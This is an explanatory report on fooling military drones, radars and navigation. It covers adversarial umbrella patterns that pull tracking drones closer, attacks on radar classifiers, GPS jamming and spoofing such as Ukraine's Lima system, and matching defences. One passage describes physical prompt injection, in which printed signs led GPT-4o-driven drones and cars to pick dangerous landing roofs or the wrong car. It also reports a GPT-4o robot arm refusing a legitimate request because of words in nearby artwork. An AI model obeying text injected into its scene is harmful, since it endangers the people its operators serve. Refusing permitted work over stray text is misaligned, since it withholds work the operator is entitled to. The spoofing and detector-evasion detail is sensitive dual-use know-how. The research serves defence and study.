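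The drone estimates its distance from a person using the height of the box its tracker draws around them. An object of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears $p = fs/d$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the box shrinks to half its height, the controller responds as if the person were twice as far away and flies the drone closer. The researchers printed optimised patterns on umbrellas. When the person being followed opens one towards the drone, the box shrinks to a small part of the pattern.

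Let $d_0$ be the original distance, $r$ the share of the umbrella's apparent height that the box covers, and $\lambda$ the umbrella's height divided by the person's. The box regains its original size, and the drone stops, at

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a starting distance of 12 m, a box covering half the umbrella brings the drone to 6 m. The drone comes closer than that only if $r$ keeps falling during the approach. The researchers therefore optimised some patterns over a simulated approach, so that the box shrinks further as the camera resolves more detail. Each metre the drone advances then increases the error and draws it closer.

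In the first physical tests, the researchers knew the tracking model and had built the drone themselves. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand instead of flying it, stopping when the tracking box was back to its original size. Patterns optimised over the approach brought it within half a metre in every run, against both trackers the team tried them on, whereas the simpler patterns never did. The drone also came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in every run, but this is weaker evidence because starting distances ran from 6 to 12 m and some runs began inside that range.

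The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing their software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 8 of 10 |

These results are the best evidence in this area because they come from real flights, but there were only ten. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The two drones that crashed also had less than 2 m to cover.

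Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looked like a small standing person. In tests on recorded video, patterns of this simpler kind had also worked better on unfamiliar trackers than those optimised over the approach, averaging 13 percent compared with 4 percent. The successful umbrella may therefore have worked like a decoy, by showing the tracker a smaller copy of the person it was following. That would explain why it worked without its designers knowing the drone's software.

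Such an attack could let an adversary capture a scout drone that keeps its distance, and then study its software. A strike drone is meant to close in anyway, so a false distance affects it less than a tracking box that slides sideways off the target. Earlier researchers had moved trackers' boxes this way with television screens, printed sheets and projectors, all of which Xie and colleagues consider hard to use outdoors. Range is another obstacle, because the umbrella worked well up to about 20 m and might work at 30 or 40 m, whereas strike drones lock on from hundreds of metres. At 500 m it would look 1/25 as wide as at 20 m.

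### Three defences against the umbrella

The team also tested three published defences, which look for inconsistent behaviour rather than a particular pattern. PercepGuard checks whether the box has behaved like a pedestrian's over the last ten frames. It raised an alarm for 61 percent of the original attacks. The researchers then made an adaptive attack by redesigning the pattern to give the false box a person's proportions, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8 percent.

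VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the results of a separate detector and a model of body posture. Redesigning the pattern cut VOGUES's alarm rate from 89 to 52 percent. A plain umbrella set it off 66 percent of the time, so an alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

VisionGuard monitors the drone's movement for sudden changes. In a flight simulator, it missed the attack at every setting, including those at which it raised false alarms during ordinary tracking. That comparison used only one attack sequence. A smooth pull is hard to detect this way because the drone also speeds up when the person it is tracking walks away.

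### False echoes

Radar operators faced this problem long before camera drones existed. A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return, and each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 m. To follow one aircraft, a tracking radar processes only echoes that arrive within a short interval around the expected delay. This interval, called the range gate, shifts as the aircraft moves.

In range-gate pull-off, a transmitter on the aircraft records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy. At first the copy overlaps the real echo but is stronger, so the gate settles on it. The transmitter then delays each copy slightly more than the last, and the gate follows the copies away from the aircraft. If the transmitter then switches off, the gate is empty and the radar has to search again.

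The false echo and the umbrella both start from a value the system already accepts, then shift the quantity it uses to infer distance. A counterfeit satellite signal can capture and drag a navigation receiver in much the same way. But the false echo and the umbrella require different knowledge. The transmitter copies the radar's own pulse, so it can work without knowledge of the radar's software, whereas most of the umbrella patterns did poorly on trackers other than the ones they were designed for. Unlike a printed pattern, the false echo also has a timing weakness. The transmitter cannot send the copy until the radar's pulse arrives, so the copy usually trails the real echo slightly, and a radar that tracks the front edge of the echo is harder to capture.

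Some newer radar designs use a neural network to identify types of jamming. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, a paper from China's National University of Defense Technology, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked such networks. They simulated ten types of jamming, including copied pulses that create false targets, and added a disturbance of at most 5 percent of the maximum amplitude. They designed the disturbance on one network and tested it on eight others, repeating this for each of the nine. On average, it misled the other networks 67 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. In a simulated receiver, the false targets kept their full strength, so a radar would still detect them but its software would misidentify the jamming that created them.

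The researchers simulated all the signals, using no radar or transmitter, because real engagement data are secret. The success rate fell to between 43 and 53 percent when they designed the disturbance on an older type of network and tested it on transformers, which relate all parts of a signal to one another at once.

### Recognising vehicles in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground by sending pulses from successive positions along its flight path and combining the echoes. It works at night and through smoke. People find these images hard to interpret, so a force with many of them probably relies on software. An adversary also has less need to make a disturbance look natural, because people would struggle to spot it in the image anyway.

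In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated metal corner reflectors placed on and around a vehicle. Each reflector returns a bright echo over about a quarter of all compass directions. The vehicle stays visible, but the software mislabels it. Earlier studies had assumed that the adversary knows the radar's viewing direction. This study used a search program to look for one arrangement that works from many angles, although it still used full details of the recognition model and the radar's specifications.

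With four reflectors, the model mislabelled 69.1 percent of the images it had previously labelled correctly. The figure was 82.2 percent with eight reflectors and 40.7 percent with three. With four reflectors placed at random, but still facing all four quarters, it was only 7.4 percent. Bright clutter alone therefore has little effect, and an adversary who can't run such a search gains little from scattering reflectors.

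Lemeire and colleagues added simulated reflectors to real radar images, and they write that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind. The images came from MSTAR, a collection US military research agencies made in the 1990s, in which all the pictures of a given vehicle type show the same scene from different angles. Because the researchers searched for and tested reflector arrangements on the same ground, the result does not show that an arrangement would still work after the vehicle had moved to another field.

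Recognition models trained on the same collection may also learn to rely on the background. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, mapped which parts of MSTAR images most influenced a model's answer and found that the surrounding ground often influenced it more than the vehicle did. If every picture of a T-72 shows the same patch of land, a model can score well by recognizing the land instead of the vehicle.

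The Fudan researchers exploited this by warping the images slightly, with a tighter limit on the central area around the vehicle than on the ground. They fooled eight models an average of 78.6 percent of the time. For one of them, ResNet, training on attacked images cut the rate from 81.7 to 63.0 percent, so most attacks still succeeded. The warping was only digital. The researchers say a physical version remains difficult, though they suggest that false radar signals might one day produce a similar effect.

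The finding may matter more to the deployer than to the adversary. All eight models recognised at least 96 percent of ordinary test images. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know how well the models recognise a tank on unfamiliar ground, where they might fail even if no adversary tried to deceive them.

A radar that uses learned methods can be harder to deceive than one that uses older methods. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of forming the close-range images used in airport screening. An attacker's transmitter could conceal or alter objects in the images, but the deep-learning methods resisted better than the classical ones. The team simulated the attacks using real signals it had recorded, because a live attack has to match the radar's timing and frequency more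 closely than cheap hardware allows. It found only a handful of published hardware attacks on this type of radar, all with custom-built sensors and simple point targets.

### Written orders in the scene

Some experimental robots and drones make decisions using a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. The model processes the operator's instruction and the camera picture together, so it may also act on words on a sign in the picture. Researchers call this physical prompt injection.

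In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to find a car from a verbal description, and a self-driving car had to choose its next move. A search program looked for wording and colours that led the model to the attacker's choice across many pictures. The table shows how often the models made that choice in pictures the search had not used.

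| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a described car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, often chose what the attacker wanted even without a sign, so adding the sign had a much smaller effect. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to redirect because it reads text better. If so, more capable models could be more vulnerable. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

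These results come from simulated or digitally edited pictures. In a complete simulated landing, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the dangerous roof in 92 percent of runs when the sign was present. The team also tested printed signs with a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another robot. Given photographs from the car's camera, GPT-4o would have driven on 4 percent of the time without a sign and about 90 percent of the time with one.

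GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. As in Waymo's school bus incidents, the system registered the scene correctly but gave the wrong thing priority, so a better camera or detector would not fix the problem.

The outcome depends on whether a model detects the text and whether it then follows it. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, separated these two steps by placing notes in front of a robot that sorts objects. The robot almost never went wrong unless the model's reasoning mentioned the note, but models often mentioned a note without following it. Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the notes and how often they followed them. Text can also mislead a model without containing an instruction. *Not What You Asked For*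 (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading words in the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

The car search is the most worrying of these tasks for a weapon, because the sign led the model to identify a civilian car as the police car it was looking for. A strike drone that worked from verbal descriptions could make the same mistake. But the attacker in these tests knew the model's instructions and could try out signs on it beforehand. Anyone can do that with a commercial model, but an adversary would probably have to capture a drone to do it with a military one.

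The experiments used research software and do not establish whether any fielded weapon uses such a model to make decisions. Public accounts of the Ukrainian and Russian drones in earlier sections describe detectors and trackers, which do not run on written instructions that a sign could override. Those accounts rarely list all the software on board, so they cannot rule out the use of such a model.

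Making the model ignore all text would be a crude defence. It would protect a drone from false written orders, but the drone would also disregard the word "ambulance" on a van. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm run by GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and moved the object anyway. In a second trial, it refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. The paper's own framework, which judges whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly, though two cases are a very small test.

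## False satellite signals and navigation without them

Many long-range weapons don't sense their targets. The crew of a Shahed drone enters coordinates before launch, and the drone flies until its estimated position matches them. Camouflage and inflatable dummies don't affect it in flight, but feeding it a false position can send it to the wrong town.

### How a receiver computes its position

Navigation satellites broadcast their positions and the exact time at which each signal leaves. They are about 20,000 km away, according to Naharnet's *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports*, so a signal takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive. The receiver multiplies this travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance, so engineers call the result a pseudorange. For satellite $i$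 it is

$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{r} \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the satellite's position, $\mathbf{r}$ the receiver's position, $c$ the speed of light and $b$ the error of the receiver's clock. The last term covers small errors such as delays in the atmosphere. The receiver has to find its three coordinates and $b$, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

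Light travels about 300 m in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond in one satellite's signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 m. Measuring the distance to within 3 m requires timing accurate to a hundredth of a microsecond. But the same error in every signal does not change the calculated position, because the receiver treats it as an error in its own clock.

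A simplified case in one dimension shows why. Put a receiver on a straight road of length $L$, with a transmitter at each end. Its distance from the first transmitter is

$$x = \frac{L + \rho_1 - \rho_2}{2}$$

To shift a receiver's computed position $x$, an adversary must change the differences between the signals' arrival times. If both signals arrive a microsecond late, both pseudoranges grow by 300 m and $x$ stays the same. If only the first is late, $x$ moves by 150 m.

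### Jamming, replay and counterfeits

Satellite signals are easy to jam because they are weak at ground level, according to *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland*, from the Finnish communications agency Traficom. A jammed receiver cannot report a position, so the drone's software has a chance to detect the jamming.

An adversary can also record real signals at one place and rebroadcast them. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the position of the adversary's antenna, $d$ its distance from the drone and $\tau$ the delay in the equipment. The drone then measures

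$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{a} \rVert + d + c\,(b+\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Since $d$ and $\tau$ are the same for every satellite, the receiver treats them as part of its clock error. It therefore computes the position of the adversary's antenna, wherever the drone really is. The adversary can replay signals without knowing any secret code, but has little choice of false position.

In full spoofing, the adversary generates the satellite signals and chooses their arrival times, so it can make the receiver compute any position. The receiver must first track the counterfeit signals instead of the real ones. It normally tracks each satellite by shifting a stored copy of the satellite's code until it matches the incoming signal, and then searches only close to that match. The careful method therefore starts with counterfeits that coincide with the real signals, makes them the stronger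 of the two, and then gradually shifts their timing. This requires a good estimate of the drone's position and speed. A cruder method jams the receiver first, so that it loses the satellites and finds the counterfeits when it searches again, but this causes a gap in the position data and a sudden jump in position.

Much spoofing is cruder still. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute told New Scientist that spoofing often consists of a fake signal with incorrect timing information, which is enough to confuse a drone (*Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*).

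### A test in New Mexico and a claim from Iran

In June 2012 Todd Humphreys, a Texas researcher, tested the careful method on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. From a hilltop more than half a kilometre away, his team sent counterfeit civilian GPS signals that made the hovering drone's receiver overestimate its height. The autopilot made the drone descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The team had the owner's cooperation and knew the drone's position, which an adversary would usually need radar to find.

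Six months earlier, Iran had displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it on to autopilot, then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. The Texas test made the Iranian account look more plausible, but military receivers can use encrypted signals that an adversary cannot generate. Neither government has published data showing which signals the RQ-170's receiver was using.

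### Ukraine's Lima system

Spoofing is now a routine part of air defence. In late 2023 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described a national system called Pokrova that could replace satellite signals with false ones along the front and over most of the country. On 26 November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones in one night. Ukraine shot down 76 and diverted 95 by spoofing, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine sends Shahed drones back to Russia and Belarus using spoofing technology*, and 43 drones flew into Belarus over three days. Ukraine has published little about Pokrova, so its contribution to these diversions is unknown. Some of the 95 may also have been unarmed decoys, which can easily be miscounted as diverted when they run out of fuel.

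Much more is known about Lima, which the Ukrainian start-up Cascade Systems developed from 2022. Melkozerova (2026), in *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles*, a report for POLITICO, writes that its stations jam satellite navigation over a wide area and also send false coordinates. Some of these coordinates are several kilometres from the weapon's true position, and others are in Lima, the capital of Peru. The army began using the system in July 2024 and extended it to civilian infrastructure in October 2025.

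A Lima station costs up to 3 million hryvnia (about €58,000), and Cascade says a major city needs 30 to 100 of them, which would cost €1.7 million to €5.8 million at that price. The company's figure is around €5 million, near the top of that range and roughly the price of one Patriot interceptor. Lima still compares favourably because, unlike an interceptor, a station can be used again the next night. Cascade had supplied more than 400 stations by May 2026.

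For *Як «Ліма» збиває ракети з курсу*, Shulman (2026) visited a position of Night Watch, the unit that operates Lima. The equipment reaches full power within five seconds of an order. The crew doesn't see whether weapons hit or miss, but commanders higher up follow their tracks and see drones begin to wander or fly in circles until they run out of fuel or are shot down.

A jammed weapon falls back on inertial navigation. Melkozerova reports an error of about 2 km for every 100 km flown, or 2 percent of the distance:

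$$\text{error} \approx 0.02 \times 50\ \text{km} = 1\ \text{km}$$

As a rule of thumb, a drone that has flown 50 km without satellite signals would miss a power station but could still hit the city around it. But if a faulty accelerometer were the only source of error, the error would grow with the square of time. A drone flying at constant speed that was 2 km off after 100 km would then have been only half a kilometre off after 50 km.

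The rule also can't hold for every weapon. A missile travelling at 2 km per second crosses 200 km of jamming in 100 seconds. With the accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared used earlier, it would drift only 50 m in that time. Jamming alone should therefore affect a fast ballistic missile far less than a slow drone, and Lima's claimed misses of hundreds of metres or more would also require feeding the missile a false position.

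A false position can also destroy the missile. *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (NV, 2026) cites officers who told The Wall Street Journal that false coordinates had made a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, correct its course so sharply that it broke up. This is physically plausible, because at 2 km per second even a turn with a radius of 20 km subjects a missile to about 20 times the force of gravity.

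### Kometa and the Ukrainian reply

In early 2025 Russia introduced improved Kometa antennas, which combine several small antennas to reject false signals. The developers of Lima say the new antennas made its earlier versions ineffective. Cascade's engineers spent three months in the laboratory and produced Lima Quant. According to 24 Канал's *Сбились с курса на 12 000 км* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, Night Watch deployed Lima Quant around Kyiv in August 2025.

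A Lima developer with the call sign Alchemist, who also serves in Night Watch, told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, 2026) that the new version prevents the antennas from recognising where the false signals come from. Alchemist also described a third kind of signal, besides jamming and spoofing, that loads false satellite data into the receiver, which keeps using the data long after the weapon has left the area. If this works as described, inertial errors keep accumulating even outside the jammed zone.

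Alchemist puts Lima's range at 300 km against Kinzhals, and NV gives up to 200 km for drones, cruise missiles and glide bombs. Signals in these bands travel in almost straight lines, so the curvature of the Earth sets a limit. For a transmitter at height $h_1$ and a weapon at height $h_2$, both in metres, the longest distance in kilometres is about

$$4.1\,\big(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\big)$$

A station with a 20 m mast can reach a drone flying at 3,000 m from about 240 km away, but it can reach one flying at 100 m from only about 60 km. The claimed ranges are therefore possible against high-flying targets. Covering low-flying targets takes many more stations, which may be why a city needs dozens.

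### Counting diverted missiles

The table gives Cascade's figures as reported in *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (Melkozerova and Hubina, 2026). The starting date for the 58 Kinzhals comes from the Kyiv Independent.

| Weapon | Diverted, according to the company | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed drones | 20,500 | 18 months to May 2026 |
| Drones of all kinds | more than 10,000 | January to March 2026 |
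| Cruise missiles | 33 | January to March 2026 |
| Kinzhals | 26 | January to March 2026 |
| Kinzhals | 58 | summer 2025 to March 2026 |
| Glide bombs | more than 98% in covered areas | not stated |

Night Watch says it stopped 58 of the 59 Kinzhals Russia fired at places it protects. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, confirmed the figure to the Kyiv Independent. The sample is large enough, since 58 successes out of 59 in a fair trial would put the true rate above 90 percent. But the unit's counting is open to doubt because all these sources want the system to succeed and none has published the list of launches. Interfax-Ukraine's *Lima EW system diverts 26 Russian Kinzhal missiles since start of year* (2026) quotes the unit as saying that Lima has passed tests by several Ukrainian agencies, but the results are not public.

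Ukraine's Air Force counted 86 Kinzhals fired at Ukraine in the four years to 24 February 2026, which allows a partial check of Cascade's figures. By those figures, Lima had diverted 32 by the end of 2025 and 58 by the end of March 2026, so its total on 24 February was between the two. Lima would therefore have diverted between 37 and 67 percent of all the Kinzhals fired in the four years, although it had been working against them only since summer 2025. That is possible if Russia fired most of them late in the war and mostly at protected places. Lima's operators and Patriot crews may also have claimed some of the same missiles.

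The trends in the two counts are harder to reconcile. Cascade's count rises from about five Kinzhals a month in the second half of 2025 to almost nine a month in early 2026, while the Kyiv Independent reports that the Air Force recorded a sharp decrease in Kinzhal attacks in recent months. The two would agree if the Air Force's figures left out missiles that went astray. But its report on the night of 28 March did list one such missile as "locationally lost", and Alchemist supplied a video of the crash site in an empty field.

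By November the count had changed again. In 24 Канал's account, Alchemist said that 33 of 62 Kinzhals broke up in flight and the others went off course. This conflicts with April's figures, in which one got through. The new total also adds only three or four launches in about seven months, after 26 in the first three months of the year. Russia may have stopped aiming Kinzhals at protected places, which would be good evidence that Lima works, or the operators may have changed what they count.

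According to the same account, Lima diverted two Oreshniks, heavier ballistic missiles that Russia fired at the Kyiv region on 24 May. One fell near garages outside Bila Tserkva, and the other broke up over the occupied part of the Donetsk region, more than 500 km from Kyiv. Stations near Kyiv, with a range of 300 km, could not have diverted the second missile, so either stations closer to the front did or it failed for some other reason.

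The Kyiv Independent describes the Iskander, a ground-launched relative of the Kinzhal, as a difficulty for Lima, although Alchemist said that recent Iskander strikes had missed by between 100 m and more than a kilometre instead of the usual 10 m. Ukrainian and Western experts told The Wall Street Journal that systems such as Lima can disrupt ballistic attacks but cannot fully replace Patriot. The newspaper also noted that ballistic missiles had repeatedly broken through Kyiv's defences in 2026, according to h.ua's *«Ліма» відхилила дві російські балістичні ракети від об'єкта в Києві* (2026).

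Lima probably diverts large numbers of drones, since the Air Force counts many as lost and operators see them circling. The near-perfect record against Kinzhals needs independent evidence.

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

Russia uses the same methods. In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone strikes on Russia's Baltic Sea ports, and some of the drones ended up in NATO countries. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace after being diverted* (2026) lists the early cases. One drone came down in Lithuania on 23 March, and two days later another hit a chimney at the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Two fell in southeastern Finland on 29 March, and border guards found one on a frozen lake on 1 April.

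On 7 May two drones flew into Latvia from Russia and damaged four empty oil tanks at Rēzekne, about 40 km from the border (Höller 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister resigned within days, and the prime minister resigned soon after. On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia.

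Such incidents continued into the autumn. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. Another drone briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November. The Latvian military had not identified its origin, according to Cole (2026) in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

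Ukraine and the Baltic governments mostly agree that the drones were Ukrainian and that Russian electronic warfare sent them off course. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, also said that Russia had diverted them deliberately. Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation of the tactic so far. But Sybiha offered no data, and Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia rather than its own route planning. In late May, a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that investigators were still trying to determine how Russia was sending the drones off course (*Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026).

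Finland has published the most careful finding, and it does not mention spoofing. In September its police and border guard concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown four armed drones off course (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* adds that the wind blew almost from the south, which would carry a drone over the Gulf towards Finland.

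Wind matters most to a drone with poor inertial sensors. If the autopilot only holds a compass heading and an airspeed, a crosswind of 5 m per second carries the drone 18 km sideways in an hour, and its position estimate does not include that drift. Good inertial sensors would detect much of the motion.

The Latvian case is less clear. At the reported drift of 2 percent, a drone would have to fly 2,000 km without satellites to end up 40 km off course, so ordinary inertial drift is an unlikely explanation. Spoofing could explain the error, but so could two or three hours of jamming and wind. Position logs would help distinguish the two, because a spoofed receiver keeps reporting false positions that appear valid, while a jammed one reports none. No government has released such logs.

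Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* reports The Telegraph's claim that Russian units in Kaliningrad redirect the drones by spoofing. Kaliningrad is more than 600 km from the eastern Gulf of Finland. By the formula above, a ground transmitter there might reach a drone at 3,000 m over southern Lithuania but could not reach one over the Gulf, so spoofing in the Finnish cases would require a closer transmitter.

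Ukraine's foreign ministry says it has intelligence that Russia aims the drones at NATO countries. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that only a relatively small number of the hundreds launched have strayed, and it attributes the straying to Russia's defensive jamming and spoofing. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately sends drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. On such a route, even a small error would take a drone across the border. Ukraine denies choosing such routes. The evidence is strong for Russian interference, weaker for spoofing in particular and weakest for a plan to hit NATO countries.

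### Where a diverted weapon lands

On 26 March 2023 a Ukrainian Tu-141, an old Soviet jet drone converted to carry explosives, crashed in the Russian town of Kireyevsk. Russia's defence ministry said its Pole-21 jamming system had disabled the drone's navigation (TASS, 2023). Defense Mirror's *Ukraine's Tu-141 Long Range Attack Drone disabled by Russian Electronic Warfare System* reports that three people were wounded and three apartment blocks damaged. A resident quoted by the Bangkok Post said there was a field only 500 metres away and asked why the drone had come down over houses.

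Jamming gives the defender little control over where a diverted weapon lands. The weapon keeps flying with its warhead intact, and its navigation error grows. Skoretskyi acknowledged to Melkozerova that diverted weapons still hit something, and that debris from an intercepted weapon does less damage than a whole one. Spoofing offers more control in principle, and Cascade says Lima directs weapons to the safest possible areas. However, the two ballistic missiles that Night Watch says it diverted from a government building in early 2026 fell into the Dnipro, which runs through the middle of Kyiv.

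Even if only a small share of drones come down in the wrong place, they can hit many buildings. If half of the 10,000 drones in Cascade's figures for early 2026 carried warheads and 2 percent of those came down on buildings, there would be 100 strikes in three months. The same drones might have done much more damage at their intended targets, but to different people. The section on the law of war covers who is legally responsible for the new victims.

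Weapons can stray for reasons other than spoofing. On 29 May 2026 a Russian Geran-2 drone, Russia's version of the Shahed, hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, and injured a mother and child. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Press release No. 112* identifies parts of a Kometa-type receiver in the wreckage. But according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block* (2026), the drone had veered off course after Ukrainian air defences hit it.

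False signals also reach receivers that nobody meant to deceive. Phones in Kyiv have placed their owners in Peru. Traficom's *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) reports that aircraft encounter interference around the clock over southern and central Finland. The National Land Survey of Finland's *GNSS jamming on the rise in Finland* lists rescue services and stock exchanges among those affected.

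### Antenna arrays

Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a jammer or spoofer usually transmits from near the ground. A receiver with several antennas can use this difference. GPS's main civilian signal has a wavelength of 19 cm. When a receiver adds the outputs of two antennas 9.5 cm apart, a signal from directly overhead doubles in strength because it reaches both at the same moment. A signal arriving along the line between them reaches the second antenna half a wavelength late, so the peaks from one antenna meet the troughs from the other and the signal cancels out.

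Software can turn such a blind spot towards a transmitter by adjusting the delay and strength of each antenna's output. An array of $N$ antennas can generally cancel interference from up to $N-1$ directions, so a city's defender needs at least $N$ well-spaced transmitters to overcome it. This is why one side keeps adding antennas and the other keeps adding transmitters. Russian arrays have grown from 4 antennas to 32, according to h.ua.

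The Kyiv Independent reports that Chinese developers then sold Russia mathematical methods that let an array cope with more transmitters than it has elements. Alchemist says 32 Lima stations are still enough to cut off a Kinzhal. If so, the weakness is in how the array works out the direction of each signal, and adding elements will not necessarily fix it. Arrays also take up space, cost money and may suppress the signal from a real satellite that lies in the same direction as a jammer.

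The Australian company Advanced Navigation makes the opposite claim to Alchemist's. David Leniewski, one of its managers, says in *How militaries survive when their drones reappear in Lima, Peru* (Biggs, 2026) that its systems can usually recognise spoofing by the direction of the signal and then switch to inertial navigation. Each man is describing his own company's product, and neither has shown a test against the other's.

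### Signed signals

Cryptography can prove that a satellite's message is genuine. The European system Galileo opened such a service to all users in July 2025. It uses a chain of secret keys, each of which gives the previous one through a function $H$ that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

$$K_{j-1} = H(K_j)$$

The satellite sends a message with a short tag computed from the message and $K_j$. About 30 seconds later it publishes $K_j$. The receiver applies $H$ to $K_j$, checks that the result is a key it already trusts, and then recomputes the tag. To produce a matching tag, a forger would have needed $K_j$ before it was public. The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock of its own, or the forger could wait for the key and pass off an old message as new.

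The signature covers the message's content but not its arrival time, which determines the pseudorange. An adversary who rebroadcasts real Galileo signals therefore passes the test, since every tag is correct. A receiver that has been tracking real satellites may detect a jump in its clock error, which would be 10 microseconds for a transmitter 3 km away. A receiver that has just come out of jamming has less to compare its clock error with. A signature also cannot help a receiver while a jammer is blocking the satellite signals.

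Encrypted military signals are harder to counterfeit because their code is secret, but replay still works against them in principle. They also require secret keys inside the weapon, and armies have good reason not to put such keys into thousands of cheap drones that may crash on enemy territory. Galileo's open service avoids this problem, but enemy drones can use it just as well.

### Checks against inertial sensors

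An adversary can't send an accelerometer a false radio signal, so inertial sensors give an independent check. Let $z$ be the satellite position, $\hat{x}$ the position predicted from inertial data, and $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_x$ their expected errors. A simple test rejects the satellite reading if

$$\frac{|z-\hat{x}|}{\sqrt{\sigma_z^2+\sigma_x^2}} > 3$$

With errors of 3 m and 30 m, as in the earlier sensor fusion example, the test rejects any difference above about 90 m. A position in Peru, 12,000 km away, fails immediately. A weapon with this check would ignore the false coordinates and fly on by inertial navigation, so the spoofing would have no more effect than jamming.

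A gradual shift is much harder to catch. If the software keeps correcting its inertial estimate with satellite readings, each small false step also shifts the prediction used to check the next one. If the software tolerates an accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, a false signal that moves away from the true position at that acceleration looks the same as a slightly faulty sensor, and after ten minutes the drone is 1.8 km off. Some spoofing can still pass the check, but the hidden error is roughly limited to what the inertial sensors might have accumulated by themselves. Better sensors drift less, which also reduces the error a spoofer can hide.

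Jamming widens that margin. After 50 km without satellites, a drone's expected error is about 1 km, so the same test accepts any position within about 3 km of its estimate. If a signal then returns, inertial data can't distinguish a real satellite signal that corrects the drift from a counterfeit that is 2 km off. A designer can program the drone to ignore satellites for the rest of the flight, but then it loses the correction it needs most. Lima, which combines jamming with false positions a few kilometres away, would exploit this weakness if its false signals got past the antenna.

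### Navigation by camera and map

Catherine Mignone's *Navigating Without GPS*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reviews the substitutes for satellite navigation and concludes that none is enough on its own. It proposes a cascade in which software tries the most accurate method first and falls back to the next when that fails. The errors below are values Mignone assumed in a simulator, not results from flights.

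| Method | What it compares with a map | Assumed error | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and map | Camera picture of the ground | 6 m | Clouds, light or season change the picture |
| Terrain profile | Height of the ground, by radar or laser | 28 m | The land is flat |
| Magnetic map | Local variations in the Earth's magnetic field | 95 m | No detailed map exists |
| Inertial only | Nothing | No limit | The flight is long |

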